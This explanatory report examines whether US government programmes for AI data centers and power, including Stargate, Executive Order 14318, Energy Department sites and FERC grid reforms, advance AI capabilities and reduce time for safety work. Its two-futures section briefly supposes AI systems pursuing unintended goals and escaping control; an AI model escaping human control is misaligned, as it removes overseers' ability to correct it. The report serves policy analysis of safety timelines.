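# Do Government-Backed AI Data-Center and Energy Programmes Speed Up the AI Race and Shorten the Time for Safety?

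## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialised chips that train and run artificial-intelligence models. The largest can draw more than a gigawatt (GW) of electricity, enough for a city the size of San Diego, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Private companies order most of this construction, known in the field as the buildout. Governments have begun to help them build faster with public land, quick permits, finance and political backing. The best-known cases are the Stargate project and several US federal orders. People disagree about how this help affects AI safety.

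Supporters want speed because they see China as a rival. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and treats electricity as the weak point, since American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. The administration proposes faster permits, a stronger grid and a larger trained workforce. On a companion web page, *AI Action Plan*, it argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. These arguments concern power and prosperity, so a supporter who wants to make a case about safety has to add that somebody will build very dangerous AI before long, and that the United States would handle it with more care than China would.

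Critics fear the speed of AI development itself. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the building of AI data centers until the country has strong national safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, gives the aim as slowing AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". After the midterm elections that November, Sanders went further and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Giella also cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed data-center construction in their area. People oppose it for many reasons, including power bills, and most of those reasons have no bearing on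 whether dangerous AI arrives sooner.

Supporters and critics of these programmes both assume that more data centers lead to stronger AI sooner, but they disagree about whether that is a benefit or a harm. The assumption may be true of only some programmes, so an assessor has to check it before weighing anything else.

### Alignment, oversight and safety time

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment research is the search for ways to produce that propensity and to test whether a system has it.

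Oversight means that people check AI systems from outside and can correct or halt a system that misbehaves. It ranges from an engineer approving an AI agent's next action to a regulator inspecting a model before release.

Safety time is the time available for alignment research and regulation before dangerous capabilities arrive. Researchers may need access to strong models before they can learn much about aligning them, whereas regulators mostly need staff, legal powers and a date to work towards. A programme can therefore set back one kind of work more than the other.

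### Why a new data center need not mean a stronger model

Compute is the computing work that AI chips can do. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models of its day, uses it in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a released model. Experimental compute helps the company decide what that run should be, by trying ideas at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that it never releases. Inference compute runs finished models for users.

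The final training run is the best-known use of an AI company's compute, but it takes a surprisingly small share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. Using stock-market filings, it puts the share at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. If both OpenAI ratios held in the same year, about one-twentieth of its compute would go into the final runs behind its named models. That figure is rough because the ratios come from different years and the second measures dollars rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often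 during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

A new data center can open without leading to a stronger model. It may serve customers other than frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the five best-resourced developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Companies such as Google and Meta also need chips for cloud customers and recommender systems. A new data center may also be used for inference, so that more people can use the same model.

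Research compute is the hard case because it can grow while training runs shrink. OpenAI put less compute into the final training run of GPT-5 than into that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, while the company's yearly spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. The compute had moved into experiments, through which a company learns how to get more from its next run. A small training run is therefore no proof that progress has slowed, and judging a new site requires knowing what its owner will do with it.

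### From gigawatts to chips

Governments and companies usually announce data centers in gigawatts, but an assessor needs to know their compute, which takes a few steps to work out from power. OpenAI's campus at Santa Teresa, New Mexico, also known as Project Jupiter, can serve as an example. Builders started clearing land there in October 2025. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Up to 2.45 GW of on-site fuel cells will supply the power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

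Cooling and other building systems use some of that power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default ratio of 1.4 between total peak power and the power of the computing equipment, or 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon that run their own very large sites. Dividing 2.45 GW by 1.4 gives 1.75 GW, which matches Epoch's published figure for the campus.

The next number is the power that one chip needs. A chip sits in a server with ordinary processors and memory, and the servers need network equipment. For a typical recent Nvidia system these extras raise the power to about 1.74 times what the AI chips alone draw. An older Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, gives a measured feel for the total. Two buildings there added 206 megawatts (MW) of computing power, and Epoch AI estimates that they hold 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips. That is 2.04 kilowatts (kW) a chip with servers and networking, or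 2.86 kW once cooling is in. If New Mexico used the same chips, the sum would be:

2,450,000 kW ÷ 2.86 kW per chip ≈ 856,000 chips

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same computing power. Epoch compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, the format that most frontier training runs use. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second. On this measure one B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, so the campus would hold about 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

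Epoch's own projection for the site is 5.1 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from the chips, because the campus should open at the end of 2028 with a newer generation. The table compares the campus with Abilene, using figures from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| | Abilene, Texas | Santa Teresa, New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Full operation (Epoch AI's estimate) | November 2026 | end of 2028 |
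| Power for computing equipment | 824 MW | 1,750 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 1.02 million | 5.10 million |
| Computing power draw per H100-equivalent | 0.81 kW | 0.34 kW |

Newer chips get more compute from the same power because their makers shrink the transistors, which lowers the energy each operation takes, and give more of the chip to the short, low-precision numbers that AI models run on. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site doubles every 7 months and the record for power every 10, which implies that compute per watt at the record sites doubles about every 23 months. Gigawatts are therefore a poor way to compare programmes from different years. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and the New Mexico site would hold three times as many with power in the same range.

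The unit measures peak speed, but chips run far slower in real work. Denain and Wu assume that a company's chips run at 15 to 35 percent of peak during the main phase of training.

### Five estimates, in order

With compute in hand, an assessor can judge a programme by making five estimates, each of which needs the one before it.

1. *The capacity added, and its date.* How much compute exists because of the programme that would not otherwise exist at that date? For New Mexico the answer is 5.1 million H100-equivalents only if the companies would never have built the campus without government help. If help merely let them finish six months sooner, the programme added that compute for six months.
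2. *The capabilities brought forward.* By how many months does the added compute advance the day when some AI system can do a specified dangerous thing, such as running a serious cyberattack unaided? This depends on how the owner splits the compute between training, experiments and inference.
3. *The response of rivals.* Other countries may build faster in reply, copy what the leader has learned, hold back, or carry on as they would have anyway.
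4. *The safety time lost or gained.* The assessor counts months for alignment research and months for oversight, and has to allow for whatever extra compute goes to safety research, and for compute overhang, the existing compute that nobody has yet used to train stronger models.
5. *The choice.* The government can speed construction up, attach conditions or steer it elsewhere, or slow it down, and the assessor compares those options on the four estimates above.

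Errors at each step of this chain carry over to the next. Epoch expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For New Mexico, that means 1.25 to 2.45 GW, or 3.6 to 7.1 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for uncertainty about the chips. If the efficiency of 2028's chips is uncertain by another factor of 1.4 and the two errors are independent, they will sometimes offset each other, and the combined 80 percent range is a factor of about 1.6, or 3.2 to 8.2 million. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the campus is unfinished and Epoch lists its cooling equipment as unknown. The estimate of capabilities then adds errors of its own.

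A permit for the New Mexico site has stormwater construction finishing at the end of 2027, and Epoch, judging by the state of the ground, assumes the whole campus will finish a year later. A year is longer than the delay that many permit reforms could hope to remove. But if the site would slip by a year with or without government help, the slip cancels out, because the assessor wants the difference between the two completion dates. The estimate can be wrong if the assessor misjudges what would have happened without the programme, and satellite images can't show that.

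Some errors can change the whole answer. If the companies would have built the same campus on the same date anyway, the programme adds no capacity and has none of the effects that depend on added capacity, however carefully the assessor has estimated the rest. A mistake about rivals can make a programme that shortens the time for safety appear to lengthen it, or the reverse. Two assessors may agree that a programme brings a dangerous capability forward by four months but disagree on whether it shortens the time for safety, if one thinks it also discourages a careless rival.

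### Two futures

The answer has to hold up in two scenarios. In the rivalry scenario, the main danger is that a hostile state gains the strongest AI first, so what matters is the lead, the number of months by which one country is ahead of its nearest rival. In the misalignment scenario, the main danger is that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and escape control, so what matters is how much safety work people finish before such systems exist.

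The *International AI Safety Report 2026* glossary describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without an AI taking over. The misalignment scenario is therefore somewhat broader than an AI seizing power.

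Nobody knows which of the two dangers will be larger. Experts in the international report disagree about how quickly capabilities will improve and how severe the risks may become. An assessor therefore makes the estimates of rivals and of safety time for both possibilities, and a programme that looks good under only one is a good choice only if that one happens.

The scenarios also do not divide neatly between the two camps. A lead can create time for safety work if the leader is willing to give up part of it by slowing down at the dangerous point, and a supporter who worries about misalignment will base the case on that. A critic who worries about China can argue that a faster American buildout provokes a faster Chinese one. Each camp's proposals also partly address the other's fear. The administration's plan includes investment in AI interpretability (working out what happens inside a model)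 and control alongside its energy measures. The moratorium bill would ban exports of American AI computing infrastructure to countries without comparable safeguards. The third estimate covers how much that would hold back a country that makes its own chips.

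## What the United States government provides to AI data centers

An assessor must know what the government provides before estimating how much capacity a programme adds. Officials and companies tend to announce everything together, so one headline figure can include private investment, foreign money, federal loans and plans that nobody has funded yet.

The government can help a data-center project by leasing out federal land, issuing permits faster, changing the rules for connecting to the electric grid, providing finance, promising to buy what the project produces, or endorsing it publicly. Each kind of help removes a different obstacle, so a company that has a site but no electricity gains nothing from an offer of more land. An assessor therefore needs to know which kinds of help a programme provides and whether the project lacked them.

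### Stargate

The federal government's role in Stargate was mostly to endorse it. President Trump unveiled the project at the White House in January 2025 with Larry Ellison of Oracle, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub* (Kimani, 2026) describes it as a private joint venture that intended to invest up to $500 billion over four years. OpenAI said at the time that it would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The companies hoped to raise and spend both sums, and neither was federal money.

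The money has come from companies and their lenders. In July 2025 Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW of capacity for more than $300 billion over five years, and SoftBank took on two further sites, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's infrastructure. Altman said this would let OpenAI pay for its chips over time instead of up front.

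Banks have also lent heavily, and have had trouble reselling the loans. Kimani, citing Business Insider, writes that they spent more than six months trying to sell $38 billion of construction debt for campuses in Texas and Wisconsin, and eventually had to sell it at a discount. If the federal government had guaranteed the debt, buyers would have had little reason to demand a discount, so the discount is fair evidence that the Treasury was not carrying the risk.

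Goldman notes that Stargate's backers presented it as a public–private partnership, partly to get projects past regulatory hurdles. She mentions no federal grant, loan or purchase. The companies chose their sites through a contest that drew more than 300 proposals from 30 states. Local governments did offer billions of dollars in tax abatements, which critics near the sites oppose.

The New Mexico campus from the previous section was one of five new Stargate sites that the partners announced in September 2025, before most of the federal measures below had taken effect.

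### What Executive Order 14318 offers

Six months after the Stargate event, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which uses several policy tools at once (*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, Federal Register, 2025). It applies to data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, which is roughly what one building at Abilene draws, and to the things they depend on, such as transmission lines, gas pipelines, turbines, reactors and chips.

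A project qualifies if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- it adds more than 100 MW of electric load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The spending test matters mainly for suppliers, such as a factory that makes turbines, because any facility that meets the order's definition of a data center already adds more than 100 MW.

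Most of the order concerns permits. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Agencies can skip the full study for categories of action that normally have no significant effect, called categorical exclusions. The order directs agencies to list their existing exclusions and work with the White House's environmental council on new ones for qualifying projects.

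Under a second change, agencies are to presume that the government lacks substantial control of a project if a federal loan or grant covers less than half of its cost, so the money alone does not trigger a NEPA review. A $10 billion campus could therefore take $4.9 billion in federal loans without the loans triggering a review.

The order also uses FAST-41, a process that Congress created in 2015 for large infrastructure projects. A federal permitting council can list a project on a public dashboard with a schedule for each review, then move it into the full process if it is eligible. Agencies are to hold one endangered species consultation covering ten years of common construction work, instead of a new one for each site. The Army must consider a new nationwide permit for work that affects rivers and wetlands.

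The order directs the Interior and Energy departments to authorise sites for data centers and lets the Defense Department lease out parts of military bases. It also requires the Environmental Protection Agency to identify contaminated sites that developers could reuse and write guidance to speed up reviews of those sites.

The order is weaker on finance. It requires the Commerce Department to launch an initiative that "could include" loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (contracts to buy a project's output in advance). The order sets no amount, and all of this support depends on money from Congress. The order also revoked Executive Order 14141, the Biden administration's order on AI infrastructure.

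*America's AI Action Plan*, which the administration published on the same day, overlaps with much of the order. Its infrastructure section recommends new NEPA exclusions, wider use of FAST-41, a nationwide water permit and federal land for data centers. It goes further than the order on the grid and security, recommending that existing power plants stay open and that hardened data centers be built for military and intelligence work. The plan only makes recommendations to agencies, so an assessor should count the order and the agency actions that followed, without counting any measure twice.

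The benefit of faster federal permitting is limited because NEPA binds only federal agencies. A private campus on private land that needs no federal permit, lease or loan requires no NEPA review. A project on Energy Department land nearly always involves a federal decision, so the order can help it more.

### The Energy Department's sites

The federal government's most visible support for AI data centers has been land. In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 of its sites as candidates for data centers. It then chose four to offer to developers first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The largest project is outside those four, at Portsmouth in southern Ohio, where the government used to enrich uranium.

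The table combines press reports with Department of Energy announcements, chiefly a fact sheet on Portsmouth (Department of Energy, 2026) and *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (Department of Energy, 2026), which covers Paducah. The Portsmouth dates come from *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

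| | Portsmouth, Ohio | Paducah, Kentucky | Savannah River, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | SB Energy, a SoftBank company | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | Amentum |
| Data center capacity | 10 GW | 1.8 GW | 1 GW |
| New power supply | 10 GW, at least 9.2 GW of it gas | 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | 2 GW, gas first and advanced nuclear later |
| Cost | $33.3 billion for gas plants and $4.2 billion for transmission; campus cost undisclosed | more than $100 billion | no published figure |
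| Completion | first 800 MW in 2028, construction until 2032 | 2031 (Kimani gives 2032) | no published date |
| Federal land | department is leasing it to an SB Energy affiliate | department selected the developer in July 2026 | department is negotiating a phased lease |
| Tenant | OpenAI, for 20 years | none as of August 2026 | none named |

Portsmouth is the furthest along. The federal government supplies the land, and SB Energy pays for faster cleanup of the site. Washington also played a part in the finance, because the $33.3 billion for the gas plants is Japanese money under a US–Japan trade and investment agreement. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), the head of the utility AEP says that this type of investment would not have been possible without the partnership between the administration, SoftBank and his company.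 He is not a neutral source, but his claim could be checked by comparing the project with what SoftBank was planning before the trade deal.

The largest guarantee at Portsmouth comes from a private company, Nvidia, which is backing the first 4.25 GW of data center capacity. According to press reports that Deutscher cites, Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI left and no other tenant replaced it, and would pay up to $105 billion towards any loss of value if SB Energy had to sell the site. A government could give this kind of guarantee, but Nvidia is giving it to secure a buyer for its chips.

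The Department of Energy reported that officials broke ground at Portsmouth on 20 March 2026, but a groundbreaking is a poor guide to progress. Eight months later, Pike County (2026) was still asking residents to comment on draft terms with SB Energy. The draft covers up to 17 buildings and would exempt each from property tax for 15 years in return for payments totalling about $1.5 billion.

The Paducah project is less certain than its $100 billion headline figure suggests. The department has announced its selection of Brookfield and NextEra but has not mentioned a signed lease. Kentucky's utility regulators must still approve the power agreement. In Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026), a Brookfield spokesperson said talks with possible users of the space were continuing. Without a tenant, it is unclear whether a frontier developer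 will use the campus. Only 30 percent of the $100 billion would go to construction, and the rest would buy equipment such as servers and chips.

Savannah River is at an even earlier stage, since Amentum has won only the right to negotiate. At Oak Ridge, the department solicited proposals for private data centers but stopped accepting them as it shifted its focus to Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The department is also drafting agreements with Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah for nuclear campuses that may include data centers, but none was final on 1 December 2026 (Boise State Public Radio, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*, 2026).

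The entries in the table add up to 12.8 GW, but only the 10 GW at Portsmouth has a developer, a lease and a tenant. Only 800 MW of that has a firm early date, and the other 9.2 GW will arrive over the following four years if the schedule holds.

The main difficulty with building data centers on federal land is supplying electricity. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* estimated energy costs at 31 candidate sites, most of them belonging to the Energy Department or the military. Nearly all 31 sites lacked enough existing generation for a gigawatt-scale campus. At that scale, the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as building the data center. RAND recommends that agencies rank sites by energy cost and grid access before inviting bids.

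### Power and the grid

A campus can get electricity from the grid, build its own plant, or do both. To use the grid, it usually applies to the local utility, and engineers study whether the lines and power plants can handle the extra demand. If they can't, somebody has to pay for upgrades, and the campus has to wait for them.

The Energy Department tried to shorten this wait in October 2025. It asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW (POWER, *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*, 2026).

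FERC chose a different route. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction either to defend their existing rules for large users or to change them. It listed five areas for reform:

- faster applications and studies;
- protection for other customers against paying for a large user's upgrades;
- rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant;
- new services for users who can cut their demand;
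- joint studies of large users and the generators that serve them.

FERC's orders to grid operators stopped short of what the administration wanted, Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. The orders themselves changed no tariff (the legal terms on which an operator provides service), according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026).

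All six operators have since filed proposals, most in mid-November. The law firm Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) concludes that the proposals share many tools but do not form a national system. New England's operator would require customers who want firm service to bring new power supply. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, already has an interruptible service that lets large users connect for up to seven years while they wait for better service.

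PJM, the country's largest grid operator, has the most ambitious proposal. It covers Ohio, so its rules matter for Portsmouth. PJM wants to study new data centers and new power plants together in a 12-month process, which it says should be twice as fast as the current one. If so, applicants would save about a year. PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first studies would then finish around the end of 2028, and any construction they show is needed would come after that. Portsmouth's first 800 MW should be running before those studies finish.

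PJM could help sooner through its new interruptible services, which it wants to start in March 2027. A data center could connect earlier if it agreed to cut its grid use within five minutes of an instruction. One failure to do so would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service. A campus with batteries or its own generators could accept these terms fairly easily. A campus that depended wholly on the grid could lose hours of work during a training run, though saving progress regularly would limit the loss.

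FERC still has to approve the proposals. In October 2026 it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut off large users that had not brought matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that the commission thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

States keep control of retail electricity service and of where projects can go, and some are slowing projects down. In August 2026, the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main grid before more developments could move forward, according to *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026).

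Cost protection can also slow a project. Holland & Knight expects developers to commit more cash and credit earlier, and to stay liable for upgrades if they delay or abandon a project. This may discourage speculative applications and so shorten the queue for serious ones, but it is an extra obstacle for developers that are short of money.

The federal government provides much more finance for electricity than for data centers. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* describes $1.9 billion from the Speed to Power programme for upgrades that let the transmission system carry more power. It also lists a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power that should add more than 16 GW of generation, and loans to restart closed nuclear plants in Michigan ($1.52 billion) and Pennsylvania ($1 billion).

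Those 16 GW exceed the data center capacity of all three sites in the table. But the power will also serve homes and factories, so an assessor can't count all of it as power for AI.

As a condition, the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge asks technology companies to build, bring or buy their own power and to pay for the upgrades they need. This should protect households from higher bills. The pledge's effect on speed depends on the site, because a company that builds its own gas plant may avoid the grid queue but has to find turbines and get a permit.

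### Purchases and the government's own computers

A promise to buy a project's output, called an offtake agreement, can help a developer borrow because lenders prefer projects that already have a customer. Executive Order 14318 allows for these agreements, but the clearest federal purchases in this area are of nuclear fuel. In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded three companies contracts of $900 million each for enriched uranium over ten years. This could eventually help reactors that power data centers, but any effect on when a data center opens is indirect.

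Federal demand can also attract private investment without a guarantee. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion to expand data centers and AI technology for federal customers (Marshall, 2025, *Trump signs order to boost AI, spur energy ‘breakthroughs’*).

On the same day, Trump signed the order for the Genesis Mission, which the administration compares to the Apollo programme. The order directs the Energy Department to build an "integrated AI platform" for science and to list technical problems that the platform could help solve. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described the aim as unifying agencies' scientific work and integrating AI into scientific tools. Most of this work connects laboratories, data and computers that already exist.

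Marshall also mentions new computing power, so the mission may add some compute. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, so the platform depends on what Congress gives the department and what companies contribute.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two new AI supercomputers, Equinox and Solstice, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with access to Oracle's computers in the meantime. The department announced them in October 2025, a month before the Genesis order, so an assessor should not count this new compute as an effect of the order. The two machines will also serve government researchers, so they may do little to bring forward the next model from OpenAI or Google.

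### Which levers can change an opening date

Some of these forms of support directly affect when a data center opens, while others only make it easier for someone else to act. From most to least direct, they are grid connection, permits, finance, land, guaranteed purchases and endorsement.

Grid connection comes first because a campus that depends on the grid cannot open until it has enough electricity to run. The time a site needs to obtain that electricity is called time to power. If a regulator lets a campus connect a year early on condition that it cuts its use when demand on the grid is high, the campus can open up to a year earlier, provided its buildings and chips are ready. But PJM's faster process will not help sites that open before late 2028.

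The government also issues permits. A missing permit can stop work, and the agency that issues it can remove that obstacle on its own. But a developer usually seeks permits while it orders equipment and arranges finance, so a permit that comes six months early saves no time if the turbines will take three years to arrive.

Finance has a less direct effect because the money still has to be spent on building a power plant or data center. It ranks above land because a project without money cannot go ahead on any site. Banks' trouble with Stargate's debt suggests that money may become a tighter limit, which would make a federal loan guarantee matter more.

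Land ranks fourth because companies have plenty of alternatives, as Stargate's 300 proposals showed. A federal site can still save time if it already has utility connections. Paducah has transmission capacity, water and fibre-optic cable, according to the Energy Department, and a developer building on an empty field would have to arrange all three.

Guaranteed purchases affect the opening date less directly, by persuading lenders that a project will have income. Endorsement comes last. It may reassure investors or hurry a local official, but its effect is hard to separate from what the companies would have done anyway.

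By this ranking, the federal government contributes little to the New Mexico campus. The campus is not one of the Energy Department's sites, its backers are private companies, and its on-site fuel cells let it avoid waiting for a grid connection of that size. The government's remaining contributions are its endorsement and any federal permits the project needs. To credit the government with an earlier opening, an assessor would have to identify a permit that was delaying construction and show that federal action got it issued sooner.

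## Estimating how much computing a programme adds, and when

The New Mexico campus would avoid the wait for a grid connection by using its own fuel cells, but these need gas from a pipeline that has not been built and requires a federal certificate. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) followed the regulatory filings and pushed their forecast of the site's first power back to 2029. In the same month, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. If federal regulators approved the pipeline sooner, the campus might open sooner, and an assessor would have to estimate how much compute the earlier opening added.

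### Additional capacity

The first of the five estimates, additional capacity, is the difference between a site's capacity over time with the programme and without it. A programme that opens a 2 GW campus a year early adds 2 GW for that year and nothing afterwards. Multiplying capacity by time gives 2 gigawatt-years. This unit lets the assessor compare a large campus that opens slightly early with a small one that would never have opened without the programme.

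An assessor has to infer from dates and documents what would have been built without the programme. Epoch AI puts the first land clearing at Abilene at the end of May 2024, almost eight months before President Trump announced Stargate at the White House. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe, the company that built the campus, applied to Texas for a 360 MW power plant five months before the announcement and had its permit six days later. It ordered ten turbines in December 2024. The announcement therefore can't account for the first two buildings. Work on the third and fourth began after it, in March 2025, but by then Crusoe already had the site, the permit and part of the power plant.

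The assessor also has to subtract the chips that a new site takes from other sites, an effect known as displacement. If Nvidia is selling every chip it can make, a new campus fills with chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and the world's total compute stays the same. If chips are sitting in warehouses because too few buildings have electricity, each new campus adds all of its chips to the total.

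OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 GW to about 2.1 GW but dropped the plan in early 2026. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, cites financing trouble, power delays, changed demand forecasts and a winter outage that damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. Sachin Katti of OpenAI said the company had chosen to put the capacity in other locations. Microsoft then took the neighbouring 900 MW site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). OpenAI may therefore have lost no compute, and Abilene will still get the extra data centers, so it would be a mistake to count the cancellation as a loss of 0.9 GW. The same mistake inflates the count when a government helps open a site whose capacity would otherwise have been built elsewhere.

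### Finding the scarcest input

A data center needs a building, electricity, chips with their memory, money, and the consent of state and local authorities. It opens when the last of these is in place. Suppose that work on all of them starts together, and that the permits take 12 months, the building 16, the chips 18, and the turbines that supply the electricity 30. The data center then opens in month 30. A programme that cuts six months from the permits doesn't change that date. A programme that delivers the turbines 15 months sooner, in month 15, brings the opening forward by only 12 months, to month 18, because the data center still has to wait for the chips.

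Knuhtsen and colleagues describe this sequence in New Mexico. The developers first planned two gas-turbine plants, each with stated emissions just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter air permit. State regulators calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In March 2026 they postponed their decision and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments. Oracle withdrew the turbines in April and applied to use fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons.

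The pipeline was the remaining obstacle. The State Land Office had already refused to let it cross state land, and the state's historic preservation office had not approved it. In May the federal regulator, FERC, opened a full review and demanded a study of routes that avoid state land. The pipeline company has since told FERC that no workable alternative exists. A quicker air permit, more land or more money would now do little for this campus.

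Epoch AI estimates that the site will be completed at the end of 2028, based partly on satellite images that show the buildings making good progress. A missing gas supply is hard to see in such images, so the regulatory filings are the better guide here.

The scarcest input is harder to identify for the industry as a whole, because companies rarely disclose what is delaying them. An assessor can look at how long suppliers' queues are, what buyers pay extra for, and which inputs sit idle.

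Cleanview reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests. Developers who build their own plants also have to wait for turbines. Lead times for combined-cycle turbines, the efficient type that most gas power stations use, reached seven years. The three main manufacturers had lost money on a gas boom in the early 2000s and had no plans to expand production much. Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines instead, but other developers followed and the wait for those grew too.

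The prices developers accept are better evidence of delay than their complaints. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, against $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without chips. Few companies would pay an extra $8 billion per gigawatt to avoid a queue unless it was delaying them. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies are also looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW while their gigawatt projects lag. They would not bother with sites that small if they had plenty of powered space.

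The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. Both facts show that running chips are scarce, but not whether the shortage is of chips or of powered buildings to house them. The time that CoreWeave, a cloud company, took to install hardware fell from about three months in May 2025 to only weeks by the end of that year, so chips were not piling up uninstalled. This is some evidence that the shortage is of chips.

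**Capital.** Epoch AI studied Anthropic's buildout in August 2026 and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute for frontier developers. But it also found that the combined capital spending of five big technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They will then depend more on borrowing, and banks have already struggled to resell Stargate's debt.

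Texas attracts companies with its natural gas and lighter rules, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, but for two months in autumn 2026 the state stopped approving gas plants for data centers. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that the state resumed approvals in November and permitted 620 gas engines for the Stargate campus in Shackelford County. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data-center permits. Elsewhere, much of the opposition has been in places with little data-center development to stop. By April 2026, at least 12 states had seen bills for a moratorium on data centers, but the Indiana counties that enacted one had no data centers, and Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition rarely stops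 a well-funded project but delays it by months.

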